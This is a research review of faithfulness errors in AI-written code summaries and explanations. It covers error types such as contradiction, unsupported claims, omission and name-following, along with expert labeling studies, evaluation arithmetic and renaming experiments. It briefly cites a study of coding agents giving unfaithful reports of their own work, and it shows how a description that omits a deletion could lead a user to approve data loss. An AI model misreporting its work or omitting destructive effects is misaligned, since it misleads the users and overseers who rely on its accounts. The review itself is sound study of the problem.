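# Faithfulness errors in neural code summarization and code explanation

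## What a description of code claims, and the ways it can be false

Code summarization is the automatic writing of code summaries, which describe in plain language what a piece of source code does, usually in one or a few sentences. A code explanation is longer and goes through the code step by step. Neural networks, mostly large language models, now write both. A description is faithful when it matches what the code does when run. Fluent descriptions are often unfaithful. They may contradict the code, add behavior it lacks, leave out an effect the reader needed to know about, or repeat what the names in the code suggest when the logic does something else.

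People read summaries to avoid reading code. *CodeSum* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which programmers saved time by reading a method's comment or skimming for keywords, and notes that human-written comments are sometimes missing, incomplete or out of date. Automatic summaries are meant to fill that gap. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) lists their uses as documentation, code review, maintenance and bringing new developers into a project. The reader may also be another program. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) mentions tools that take a summary as input to translate code, write tests or locate bugs. A person may also read a description when a coding agent asks permission to run a command. All these readers rely on the text because checking the code takes more effort, so a false statement has a good chance of going unnoticed.

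According to Farjana and colleagues, the earliest systems filled in templates or picked out keywords by frequency. Researchers then began to treat the task as translation. Hu and colleagues collected 588,108 Java methods, each with the first sentence of its programmer's comment, and used them to train a model in which one recurrent network encodes the code token by token and another produces the sentence word by word. The model did poorly when the right description depended heavily on the names the programmer chose. Models of that era could also succeed without capturing much of what the code did. In *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, Wang and Wang (2023) studied two models that predict a method's name from its body. They could almost always cut the method down to one or two statements without changing the prediction. Transformers, the network design behind current language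 models, became dominant from about 2019. Since 2022 the field has moved to general models such as GPT-4, which can summarize code that a user pastes in without special training on pairs of code and comment. Their summaries are longer, so they contain more claims that can be wrong.

### Behavior, intent and two meanings of faithfulness

A program's behavior is what happens when it runs, and its intent is what its author wanted it to do. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) treats these as two channels of meaning, in which the program's logic determines the behavior and its human-readable names convey the intent. The paper includes test cases where the two channels conflict, such as a function named `compute_max` that adds up numbers. Running the function shows that it computes a sum, but not whether the author wanted a maximum and made a mistake.

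Many ordinary comments combine claims that can be checked against the code with claims that may not be. *Developer-Intent Driven Code Comment Generation* (2023) sorts comments by whether they cover what a method does, why it exists, how to use it, how it works inside, or what conditions hold before and after it runs. One of its examples is "Get a copy of the map (for diagnostics)". A reader can confirm from the code that the method gets a copy of the map, but the code may contain no evidence that the copy is for diagnostics.

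Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, count a comment as accurate only if no phrase in it falsely describes the code's behavior or intent. They found false statements in about a fifth of GPT-4's comments. In one example, a method sets the compression for an archive file. The generated comment says that every option on a certain list is allowed, but the developer's comment limits the choice to four, and nothing in the method or its class shows this limit. In another, the code returns "not a number" when a parameter is zero or negative, but the generated comment says it raises an error. Calling the method with zero would expose the mistake, but a programmer who trusted the comment might write code to catch an error that is never raised.

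Faithfulness, as defined above, concerns behavior, and Dristi and Dwyer measure it by having a language model rewrite the code from its summary. They give the model only the summary and an outline of the function (its name, inputs, outputs, and the libraries it imports), then run the original and rewritten versions on the same inputs. The summary's correctness is the fraction of these inputs on which the two versions give identical output.

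Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a quite different sense, to mean that the reasons a model gives for its output match what caused that output. This report calls it self-explanation faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should judge it separately from plausibility, since a convincing reason need not be the real one. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate a test for it. A model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the experimenter inserts one word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer has to mention the inserted word.

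Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Across 18 recent models, explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and perfect prediction. This is fairly encouraging evidence about models' explanations of themselves, but it has little bearing on their explanations of code. "This script deletes files" is a claim about the script, which someone can check by running it on a test directory. To check "I refused to run it because it deletes files", a claim about the model, an experimenter would remove the deletion and see whether the model still refuses.

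### One script, five descriptions

Take a script named `backup.sh` that runs a single command:

`rsync -a --delete notes/ /mnt/backup/`

rsync copies files from one place to another. According to its manual, `-a` makes it go through all subdirectories and preserve attributes such as permissions and modification times. The slash after `notes` makes it copy the contents of that directory without creating a `notes` directory at the destination. By default, it transfers any file whose size or modification time differs, replacing the copy already there. `--delete` removes anything from the destination that is missing from the source. According to the manual, this option "can be dangerous if used incorrectly", and users should first do a trial run with `--dry-run`, which changes nothing.

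Almost everything this command does is a side effect, meaning a lasting change other than a returned value, such as a deleted file, a network request, or an altered setting. Here are five descriptions of the command.

| Kind | Description |
|---|---|
| Faithful | Makes `/mnt/backup/` match `notes/`: copies new and changed files over, replacing the copies there, and deletes anything in `/mnt/backup/` that is not in `notes/`. |
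| Contradiction | Copies new and changed files from `notes/` to `/mnt/backup/` and leaves all other files there alone. |
| Unsupported claim | Every night, makes `/mnt/backup/` match `notes/`, deleting whatever is not in `notes/`. |
| Omission | Copies new and changed files from `notes/` to `/mnt/backup/`, preserving permissions and modification times. |
| Name-following error | Keeps a safe copy of every version of your notes. |

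A contradiction is a statement that the code shows to be false. For example, the `--delete` flag in the command contradicts the claim that other files are left alone. An unsupported claim describes behavior or parts for which the code gives no evidence. The claim that `backup.sh` runs every night is unsupported because nothing in the script sets a schedule. It may still be true, since a scheduler elsewhere on the machine could start the script. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a study of agents' accounts of their own work, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction and note that missing support does not by itself make a claim false. But the reader cannot see that the support is missing. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) consider such additions more deceptive than a misreading of the code, because they present ungrounded claims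 as fact.

Many papers call these two errors intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, terms that *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) adopts from research on ordinary text. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for output that is confident yet unfounded, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell apart from an ordinary mistake. Comparing the description with the code avoids the need to make this distinction.

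A name-following error is a false description that matches what an identifier suggests instead of what the logic does. An identifier is a name that a programmer chose for a variable, function or class, and it does not determine what the code does. File names such as `backup.sh` can mislead in the same way. Many people expect a backup to keep old versions, but this script keeps none. It does not use rsync's `--backup` option, which preserves replaced and deleted files. Maharaj and colleagues found a real case in a Java method called `getJobID`, which takes a job's name and returns −1. The model's summary said that the method connects to a database and looks up the job, though no database appears in the code.

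These labels overlap. "Keeps a safe copy of every version" is also a contradiction, and the database in the `getJobID` summary is also an unsupported claim. Contradiction and unsupported claim describe how a statement relates to the code, whereas name-following is a guess about where the statement came from. A single summary can suggest that guess, but confirming it takes an experiment that changes the names and keeps the logic the same.

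An omission is an effect of the code that matters to the reader but that the description does not mention. Unlike the other examples in the table, the example of an omission contains nothing false. But the description also fits `rsync -a notes/ /mnt/backup/`, the same command without `--delete`. That version leaves extra files in place. A reader with only the description cannot tell which command is about to run, and will probably assume the harmless one. If `/mnt/backup/` also holds a folder of photographs that was never in `notes/`, the reader who approves the command loses the photographs. If the reader accidentally deletes a note on Monday and the script runs that night, it also deletes the backup copy the reader was counting on.

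Every summary leaves something out, and the faithful description above reasonably skips the permissions. Good documentation requires such omissions. *Precision in Practice* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four documentation experts at Huawei's HarmonyOS project rejected 57.4% of the generated summaries they judged, mostly for reasons other than inaccuracy. Needless implementation detail was one of their main complaints. Whether a missing detail counts as an omission error therefore depends on who is reading and what they are about to do. Someone tracking down a permissions fault would care about `-a`, and almost any reader about to run the script would care about the deletion.

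This dependence on the reader makes omissions harder to label than contradictions, and some of the best-known labeling schemes leave them out. Maharaj and colleagues did not ask annotators to rate completeness. Bae and colleagues check each sentence for a wrong name, a wrong type, wrong functionality and irrelevant content, and average the results. The description in the table that has the omission would get a perfect score. The regeneration method of Dristi and Dwyer could in principle detect the omission, because a model that saw only that description would likely write the command without `--delete`. If both commands were run on ten pairs of test directories, and four of the destinations held extra files, the results would agree on six pairs, for a score of 0.6. The method would detect the difference only if the comparison covered the files left on disk as well as the printed output.

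### The arithmetic of checking

Studies of these errors report their results in a few statistics, which are easier to follow with an invented example. Suppose experts read 100 descriptions and judge 20 unfaithful, and an automatic checker flags 25 of the same 100.

| | Experts: unfaithful | Experts: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Checker passes it | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) |

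Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of unfaithful descriptions that the checker catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67, and it is low whenever either of them is low. Plain accuracy is 85%, only five points above what a checker that never flagged anything would score. Some papers report macro-F1, which is the average of this F1 and a second F1 computed with "faithful" as the class to find. The second F1 is 0.90 here, so macro-F1 is 0.78.

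Precision also depends on how common the errors are. If the same checker reviews 100 descriptions of which only 4 are unfaithful, it still catches three quarters of the unfaithful ones (3) and wrongly flags one in eight of the faithful ones (12). Only 3 of its 15 flags are correct, so precision drops from 60% to 20% although the checker has not changed. This matters for reading benchmark results because researchers often add errors to a test set on purpose. Bae and colleagues, for instance, instructed a model to put at least one false sentence into every summary in their test set.

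The same two measures can grade a single description. Precision is the share of its claims that are true, and recall is the share of the important effects that it mentions. The description that illustrates omission in the `backup.sh` table makes three claims (it copies new and changed files, preserves permissions, and preserves times). All are true, so its precision is 100%. It covers two of the three important effects (adding, replacing, and deleting files), so its recall is 67%. A study that checks only the claims a description makes measures precision and cannot detect the omission. For harmful effects, the miss rate is more informative. It is the share of those effects that descriptions omit or misstate. If ten scripts each delete something, and seven descriptions mention the deletion, two omit it, and one denies it, the miss rate is 30%.

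When experts and a checker give grades instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers report the correlation between the grades, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement). Suppose experts grade four descriptions 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a checker scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and gives 0.83. Spearman's uses only the rank order and gives 0.80. Kendall's compares the descriptions two at a time. The checker orders five of the six pairs as the experts do and reverses one, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Because the same data can produce all three figures, a Kendall's correlation of 0.67 in one paper may be no worse than a Pearson's correlation of 0.83 in another.

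Correlation can also be calculated for yes-or-no labels, and it is 0.58 for the table of 100 descriptions. Cheah and colleagues apply it to self-explanations by correlating whether an inserted word changed the model's answer with whether the explanation mentions that word. A model that mentioned every inserted word would never omit an influential one, but its correlation would be zero.

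## Expert comparison of summaries with code: how often they are wrong

The most direct way to measure faithfulness is to have people who know the programming language read each description beside its code and mark what is false. Four studies have done this for descriptions that models wrote without being told to include mistakes. Kang and colleagues and Maharaj and colleagues studied descriptions of Java methods, and Bae and colleagues added Python functions. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, studied commit messages, which are short notes that record what a change to code does, and review comments, in which a colleague points out a problem with a change.

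| Study | Descriptions | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 540 comments on 180 Java methods | StarCoder, GPT-3, GPT-4 | False statement in at least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3's and a fifth of GPT-4's |
| Maharaj and colleagues | 411 summaries of Java methods | Seven open models from the Llama 3, CodeLlama, Granite and Mistral families | 130 summaries faulty (32%) |
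| Bae and colleagues | 300 summaries of 100 Python and Java functions | Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama, GPT-4o-mini | 384 errors (1.28 per summary) |
| Liu and colleagues | 804 commit messages and 792 review comments | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, CCT5 | 14.2–21.6% of commit messages and 42.8–47.0% of review comments faulty |

These models are now old. None came out after 2024, and several were small even then. The rates also leave out omissions almost entirely.

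### How the experts labeled

Kang and colleagues gave each model methods without their comments and asked for new comments. The first author then compared each new comment with the programmer's own, the code, and the other methods that the code calls. The second author labeled a subset and discussed it with the first. The first author's labels matched the outcome of that discussion in 87% of cases, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the first author took part in it. Some comments were hard to judge without specialist knowledge, and only 141 of GPT-3's 180 had an unambiguous label. With 180 comments per model, sampling error alone makes GPT-4's rate uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

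Maharaj and colleagues checked summaries in finer detail. They listed the code elements each summary mentioned, such as variables, functions and data types, and eight Java programmers judged whether the summary described each one correctly. A summary with at least one wrong element counted as faulty. All the programmers had at least a master's degree, and they averaged more than four years of Java experience, yet they often had to search online documentation and needed 30 minutes or more per summary. The researchers therefore kept only about a tenth of the summaries they had generated.

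Two groups of these programmers independently labeled 222 of the summaries, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. For example, two raters who each flag 30% of items at random would agree on 58% of them. If they instead agree on 88%, their agreement is 30 points above chance out of a possible 42, which gives a kappa of 0.71.

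Agreement was much lower for code changes. The two annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues, both authors with at least five years' experience, used a flowchart. They accepted any text that meant the same as the human-written one and checked the rest for conflicts with the code, with the task or within the text itself. In a first trial of 150 samples per task, their kappa was 0.36 for review comments and 0.30 for commit messages. In a second trial, it rose to 0.56 and 0.38. After discussion it was at least 0.96, and the annotators then split the remaining samples and checked each other's work. The scores before discussion better show how differently two experienced readers judge the same text.

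Bae and colleagues used three annotators and counted an error only if at least two of them made the same comment about the same passage. This rule removes idiosyncratic complaints, but it also discards real errors that only one annotator noticed.

Experts can also be wrong together. Three of these papers print an example of an error that looks correct on inspection:

- Liu and colleagues fault the commit message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3" because, in their reading, the change adds support for versions below 3. But the old code read the file in one way for all versions. The change keeps that method for versions below 3 and adds another for version 3 and above. The programmer's own message also describes it as support for version 3.
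- Bae and colleagues fault a summary for stating that Python's `inspect.getfullargspec` retrieves a function's full argument specification, which is what it does.
- Maharaj and colleagues fault a summary for stating that a method returns a database connection with `returnBrokenResource` if the variable `success` is false. The code never tests `success` before that call, but it makes the call in the same error handler that sets `success` to false, so the summary fits the behavior.

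Three examples cannot show how often this happens. Still, authors tend to print their clearest cases, so the labels probably include some false alarms.

### What the errors were

Kang and colleagues sorted the errors in GPT-3's comments into four types, which they rank from least to most severe:

- **Wrong intent.** The comment conflicts with how the programmer meant the method to be used, as in the example of the archive that supports only four compression options.
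- **Nonexistent reference.** A comment on a method called `getOptions` pointed readers to an `addOption` method that the relevant classes do not have.
- **Missing context.** One method returns an object of a class called `Node`. According to the comment, the object includes its start and end locations in the source code. The class has no such fields, but the model had not seen it.
- **Mischaracterized code.** The model had the relevant lines and still got them wrong.

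In the example of mischaracterized code, GPT-3's comment said that a method raises an error, but the code returns "not a number". The method computes a function related to the Gamma distribution in statistics. GPT-3 correctly identified the parameter `a` as the distribution's shape parameter, so it got the mathematics right but misdescribed the code. Raising an error is a common way to handle invalid input, and the comment would have been correct for many similar methods.

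Missing context and mischaracterized code were the two more common types, and running the code can often expose both.

The patterns that Bae and colleagues found describe which part of a summary is wrong.

| Pattern | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeLlama | GPT-4o-mini | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong functionality | 51 | 55 | 28 | 35% |
| Irrelevant content | 39 | 52 | 36 | 33% |
| Wrong type | 24 | 24 | 10 | 15% |
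| Wrong name | 14 | 23 | 15 | 14% |
| Other, mostly repetition | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3% |

In a typical name error, a summary refers to a function as `should_exclude` when its name in the code is `should_remove`. In one type error, a model wrote that `return_package` returns a package's name as text, when it returns the package object. The irrelevant content category includes unsupported claims but also some true statements, such as one summary's explanation that UTC is the world's main time standard. Without the irrelevant and "other" categories, 244 errors remain, or 0.81 per summary.

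In this small sample, GPT-4o-mini made roughly half as many functionality errors as either of the other models, but its summaries had almost as much irrelevant content as Qwen2.5-Coder's.

Maharaj and colleagues asked their annotators for the cause of each error. The annotators attributed 52.1% of the errors to complex code, typically long conditions, several function calls in one expression, recursion, or functions that share a name. Insufficient knowledge came second, for example when the code used a library that was unfamiliar to the model or missing from the excerpt. In one such error, the model wrote that a method checks whether a database result is null and raises an error if so, but the method only fetches a value from the result and converts it to text. Name bias, the cause of name-following errors, accounted for 13.2%. The remaining errors came from comments and log messages in the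 code. In one case, a model took the input format from a commented-out line, although the line that runs expects a different format.

The annotators inferred these causes from the code and the summary, and could not see why the model produced that summary. Almost all of them found it hard to separate insufficient knowledge from name bias, because when a function is undefined, the model has little to go on except its name. The figure for complexity also lacks a baseline. If complex methods contained half of all the elements described, they would account for about half of the errors even if complexity made no difference.

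For code changes, the most common fault in both tasks was contradicting the code. One model suggested that `orderPathKey` should be `orderPath`, though `orderPathKey` appears nowhere in the change. Another suggested using `Trim()`, a function that removes surrounding spaces, though the new code already used it.

But Liu and colleagues' headline rate for review comments includes more than false statements about code. It also counts comments that stray from the task, such as those that merely describe the change, even though these may be entirely true. On average, at least 15.9% of the review comments from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 had this fault. Without it, the two models' combined rate would be at most about 31%. CCT5, a much smaller model built for code changes, rarely strayed (0.8%), but 14.0% of its review comments contradicted themselves or made no sense.

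### Why the rate depends on the unit

The same labels can make a model look very reliable or rather unreliable, depending on whether errors are counted per code element or per summary. In the data from Maharaj and colleagues, annotators marked 9,024 descriptions of code elements as correct and 303 as incorrect, after setting aside 606 whose sentences were not really about the element. The error rate per element is about 3.2% (303/9,327), but 32% of the summaries contained at least one error.

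The gap arises because each summary describes many elements, about 22.7 on average. If each had an independent 3.2% chance of being wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error would be

1 − (1 − 0.0325)^22.7 ≈ 0.53

If errors were independent, 217 of the 411 summaries (53%) would be expected to contain at least one, but only 130 (32%) did. The errors cluster, so a faulty summary had 2.3 wrong elements on average instead of the expected 1.4. Differences in length explain only a little of this. Even if half the summaries described 10.4 elements and half described 35, independent errors would still make 49% of summaries faulty.

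The clustering of errors has several likely causes. A model that misreads one condition may then misdescribe everything that depends on it, and a model is more likely to make several mistakes on a difficult method. Labeling also accounts for some of the clustering, because a false sentence that mentions three variables can make all three count as wrong. Whatever the cause, a reader who finds one false statement in a summary should trust the rest of it less.

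Bae and colleagues found 93 errors in 100 summaries by GPT-4o-mini. One summary can contain several errors, so the number of faulty summaries could be 93 or far lower. If the errors clustered as they did in the data from Maharaj and colleagues, about 40 summaries would have been faulty. This estimate is only an illustration, because the two studies define an error differently.

The measured error rate also depends on what the experts check. Maharaj and colleagues asked the models to include each method's business purpose, which code often does not reveal. Because their labels attach to code elements, a false claim about the purpose could go unlabeled if it named no code element. Kang and colleagues looked for a false phrase anywhere in the comment. Their stricter test would probably have found more than 130 faulty summaries in Maharaj and colleagues' set.

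### Length, missing context and the choice of code

With an error rate of 3.2% per element, and again assuming independence, a summary that describes three elements would contain at least one error about 9% of the time, compared with 53% for one that describes 23. This may partly explain why commit messages, which are usually about a line long, had the lowest error rates in the four studies.

However, summary length is a poor guide to which model is more faithful. In the study by Maharaj and colleagues, Llama 3 70B wrote the longest summaries, about twice as long as those of Granite 20B, yet 8.7% of the elements its summaries mentioned had no match in the code, compared with 19.6% for Granite. An automatic search did the matching, so the unmatched elements include harmless rewordings as well as inventions, but Llama's summaries still seem to have been closer to the code.

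Models make errors when they describe code they have not seen. Bae and colleagues deliberately chose functions that depend on code elsewhere. In their prompt, they asked for "the implementation details" of any methods the function uses, but supplied only the function itself. Unless the model already knew those methods, it had to guess or ignore part of the request. A tool with access to the whole project would therefore probably make fewer errors than they counted.

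There is some direct evidence that context helps. Farjana and colleagues describe a test of ProConSuL, a system that gives the model information from the rest of the project. Two experts labeled summaries of 25 C and C++ functions, and ProConSuL's summaries had the lowest rate of factual errors. The sample is small, and Kang and colleagues give two other reasons for caution: the necessary context can grow quickly, since each class a method uses may depend on others, and the model in the Gamma example had all the code it needed.

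Commit messages had lower error rates than summaries of whole methods, even though the model sees only the changed lines and a few around them. Review comments on similar fragments had much higher error rates. Liu and colleagues suggest that the task explains the difference. A commit message can restate what is visible in the change, but a review comment has to identify a problem, and if the code is sound, the model may well invent one.

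Finally, the researchers' choice of code affects the error rates. Kang and colleagues picked the methods with the longest human comments, from files in which programmers had fixed bugs. They preferred long comments because detail makes labeling easier and suggests that the method is important. A detailed comment probably also suggests that there is a lot to explain, so simple methods would likely have produced fewer errors, though the summary of `getJobID`, a simple method, still invented a database lookup.

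Another bias works in the opposite direction. All four studies used public code, much of it from popular projects, and the models may have seen that code and its documentation during training, a risk Kang and colleagues acknowledge. Errors could be more common in summaries of new private code, which the models could not have seen.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to give a hand-labeled rate of false statements in code summaries from models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on questions about code. Most were from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and o3. On average, the models included false information in their answers to 58.3% of the questions. Grok 4 did best, with false information on 6 of 15 questions (40%), while o3 gave false information on 10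 (67%).

The researchers took the questions from real discussions of code changes on GitHub, five each for Java, Python and C++. One was whether it matters that a line of C++ looks up a value with `at` instead of square brackets. It does, because the surrounding method isn't allowed to modify the object, and square brackets can insert a new entry. For each question, they wrote small programs to confirm the right answer and drew up a detailed grading scheme, which took 12 person-hours on average. Three of the researchers graded every response, with almost perfect agreement.

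This is careful work, but 58.3% is not an estimate for summaries, because the questions covered points that had puzzled a human reviewer. A model writing a summary can pass over a difficult point that a direct question forces it to address. Fifteen questions is also a very small sample, so Grok 4's 6 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 68%. The result does show that leading models of 2025 still made false statements about real code when the question was hard. It also shows that models with fewer false statements can still give worse answers overall. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were next best after Grok 4, with false information on 7 questions each, but they scored lower overall than many other models, mostly because they left out relevant information.

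Other recent work does not measure how often summaries are wrong. Dristi and Dwyer compared summaries from 11 models by regenerating the code from them, which scores behavior but does not count false statements. *Agent4cs* (2026), which presents a system for summarizing large codebases, compares function summaries by their similarity to reference texts, by scores from model judges and by human evaluation. These scores do not translate into an error rate, and they depend on the judge. GPT-5 often gave smaller models an average below 3.0, while GPT-4.1 gave higher scores.

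*Remember Your Trace* (2026) describes a system that documents whole software projects, checks each document automatically, and revises those that fail. The researchers read 29 documents that never passed the check, which should have been among the system's worst, and found no factual error that could mislead a user. This result is encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own system and did not inspect a random sample of finished documents in the same way.

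*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) reports a manual assessment of 269 ChatGPT review comments that matched nothing a human reviewer had raised. The researchers judged 68 of them (25%) "not meaningful". In one, ChatGPT warned that two new log statements could produce duplicate messages, but they are in opposite branches of a condition, so only one can run. Another 32% were generic remarks, such as a request to double-check the change. The 25% is lower than the 43–47% that Liu and colleagues found, but "not meaningful" covers usefulness as well as truth, so the difference does not show that newer models make fewer false statements.

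## Experiments that set names against logic

IBM's Granite 20B summarized `getJobID` as performing a database lookup, although the method only returns −1. Maharaj and colleagues concluded that the model had relied on the method's name. Another summary in their study mentions a "Hub" API that does not exist, apparently because the method being summarized can raise an error called `HubException`.

Their 13.2% figure for name bias depends on guesses like this one. A method called `getJobID` usually does look up a job, and the model may have seen many like it in training. The invented database could come from the name, from memorized code, or from both. An experimenter can test these explanations by changing the code and seeing how the description changes.

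### Three ways to change the code

Take a short Python function that returns the largest item in a list:

```
def largest(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

| Change | Example | Correct summary | What a worse summary can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the names | `largest`, `values` and `best` become `f1`, `a` and `b` | Returns the largest item | The model was getting information from the names. The new summary may be vague without being false. |
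| Give false names | `largest` becomes `average` | Returns the largest item | If the summary mentions an average, the model followed the name. |
| Change the logic | `>` becomes `<`, and the names stay | Returns the smallest item | If the summary still mentions the largest item, the model followed the name or remembered the usual function. |

If the experimenter replaces each name everywhere it occurs, the Python function behaves the same, so a correct summary of its behavior stays correct. Changing the comparison in the function changes its behavior, which then requires a different summary.

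An experiment can make names conflict with what the code does by changing either the names or the logic. A function that finds a maximum still contains the usual loop under a false name, and a model may recognize that loop. When only the comparison in the loop changes, almost everything looks like the usual function, and the altered character is easy to miss.

### Removing the names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues replaced the names in code with neutral placeholders such as `var1`, long strings of near-identical characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds up numbers. They applied these four schemes to ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, and to solutions to programming contest problems, where names are short and generic. The median variable name has about eight characters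 in ClassEval and two in the contest code.

Four models summarized the original and renamed code, and one of them, GPT-4o, also graded the summaries. On ClassEval, the score for GPT-4o's whole-class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 after renaming, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. On contest code, no model lost more than six points. One contest function turns a string into a palindrome, and the models described it correctly whatever its variables were called, because its purpose is clear from a few lines of logic.

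Renaming made the ClassEval summaries worse by shifting them from the code's purpose to its individual steps. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized one class as a Minesweeper game and explained how a player wins. After renaming, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and counts neighboring cells, but never mentioned a game. The second summary is much less useful, though not necessarily false.

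The grading could not distinguish these two faults because, according to the published prompt, GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference summary and did not see the code. An accurate description of grid updates would score badly against a reference that describes Minesweeper. The summary scores also combine the renaming schemes, so the 58.7 does not separate the effect of missing names from that of misleading ones.

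Scores based on shared words have a similar weakness. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, measured how much each summary's wording overlapped with the reference. GPT-4o-mini scored 17.8 out of 100 with the original names, 14.4 with neutral names and 13.7 with false ones, so most of the drop came from removing the original names. They also shuffled all the words and symbols in each function. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 15.0 on this scrambled code, the same as on intact code with neutral names, so the measure mostly rewards words on the right topic.

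Predicting a program's output should be a cleaner test because the answer does not depend on names. Le and colleagues gave the four models 37 ClassEval samples and 96 contest solutions, all with fairly complex logic, and ran each one five times. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across the models, in percentage points.

| New names | ClassEval | Contest code |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral placeholders | 4 | 7 |
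| Near-identical strings | 9 | 14 |
| Terms from another field | 2 | 9 |
| Misleading names | 4 | 3 |

Renaming variables to near-identical strings did more harm than giving them misleading names, probably because variables that look alike are hard to keep track of, as they would be for people. Misleading names would have done the most harm if the models had simply relied on what the names mean, so some of the damage from renaming is unrelated to meaning.

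Memory seems to explain another part. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that changed the outputs, and counted how often a model still answered with the old output. On contest code with its original names, GPT-4o did so for 13 programs. The number fell to 5 when near-identical strings replaced the names, and to 2 when misleading names did. Familiar names apparently helped the model recall the old answer.

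### Names as evidence

Relying on names is arguably not a fault, because programmers choose them to tell readers what code is for. A summarizer that ignored names would discard evidence. For example, a reader cannot tell from arithmetic on a grid that the code belongs to a game. Names matter even more when a function calls another whose code the model cannot see. Shen and colleagues accept this point and do not recommend that models ignore names.

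Relying on names can reduce the number of errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of function names are accurate and that a model misreads the logic of 5% of functions. The model would describe 2% of functions wrongly if it used only their names, compared with 5% if it used only their logic. Training on ordinary code therefore rewards relying on names.

But the 2% includes buggy functions, functions changed without being renamed, and code written to deceive, which are the cases where a reader most needs the description to follow the logic. The name `getJobID` may reflect its author's plan to write a lookup, but the summary described the lookup as if the method already performed it. A better summary would have stated that the name suggests a lookup but the method always returns −1.

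The objection therefore holds for experiments that only remove names. The fall from 87.3 to 58.7 measures how much the models learned from names, not how often they describe code falsely. To measure that, an experimenter has to make the names and the logic disagree, and show that the logic alone contains enough information for the right answer.

### Giving code false names

Shen and colleagues took about 600 functions and replaced the names each one defines (its own name, its parameters and its variables) with names from another, randomly chosen function. They kept the names of outside functions, since changing those could change what the code does. They then showed each model the code with two descriptions, the correct one and the one that belonged to the other function, and asked which was right. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

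| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Another function's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The middle column addresses the objection about evidence. With neutral names, three of the four models still picked the correct description about 99% of the time, so the rest of the code gave them enough evidence. With false names, the same models picked the description of a different function in 21% to 27% of cases because they gave the names too much weight.

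These percentages do not carry over to everyday summaries. The models had to choose one of two descriptions and could not answer that the names seemed wrong. Every name in the function was false, which rarely happens by accident. The false names also came from the same function as the false description, so the two often shared words. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

When the models wrote summaries freely, the false names had less influence. The summaries resembled the other function's description more than they resembled a random one, but were still closest to the correct description. A typical summary therefore mixed the two functions, which is arguably harder for a reader to notice than a description of a completely different function.

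In one example, Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the start of a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a list's numbers from their mean. The model completed the function correctly when the code used its original names or neutral ones. When the function was named `even_odd_count` and the variable that held the mean was named `even_count`, the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference between the counts, even though the line directly above still computed the mean.

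The function's name seems to matter most. When the researchers changed one name at a time, changing the function name reduced the summaries' word overlap the most, even though it occurred only 1.1 times per function on average, while parameters occurred more than three times. Function names usually describe what the whole function does, which a summary must also describe.

Misleading names have little effect when one or two lines of code are enough to determine the answer. In another test, Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as text or number. The type was always clear from the surrounding code. Names that suggested the wrong type changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

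This contrast suggests that names mislead most when the model has to combine many lines into one statement of purpose. Short commands may therefore be somewhat less at risk. In the `backup.sh` script, the `--delete` flag is in the only line that runs, so a model has less reason to depend on the file's name. A long script that deletes files through several functions with harmless-sounding names would be harder to summarize correctly, though neither test covers shell scripts.

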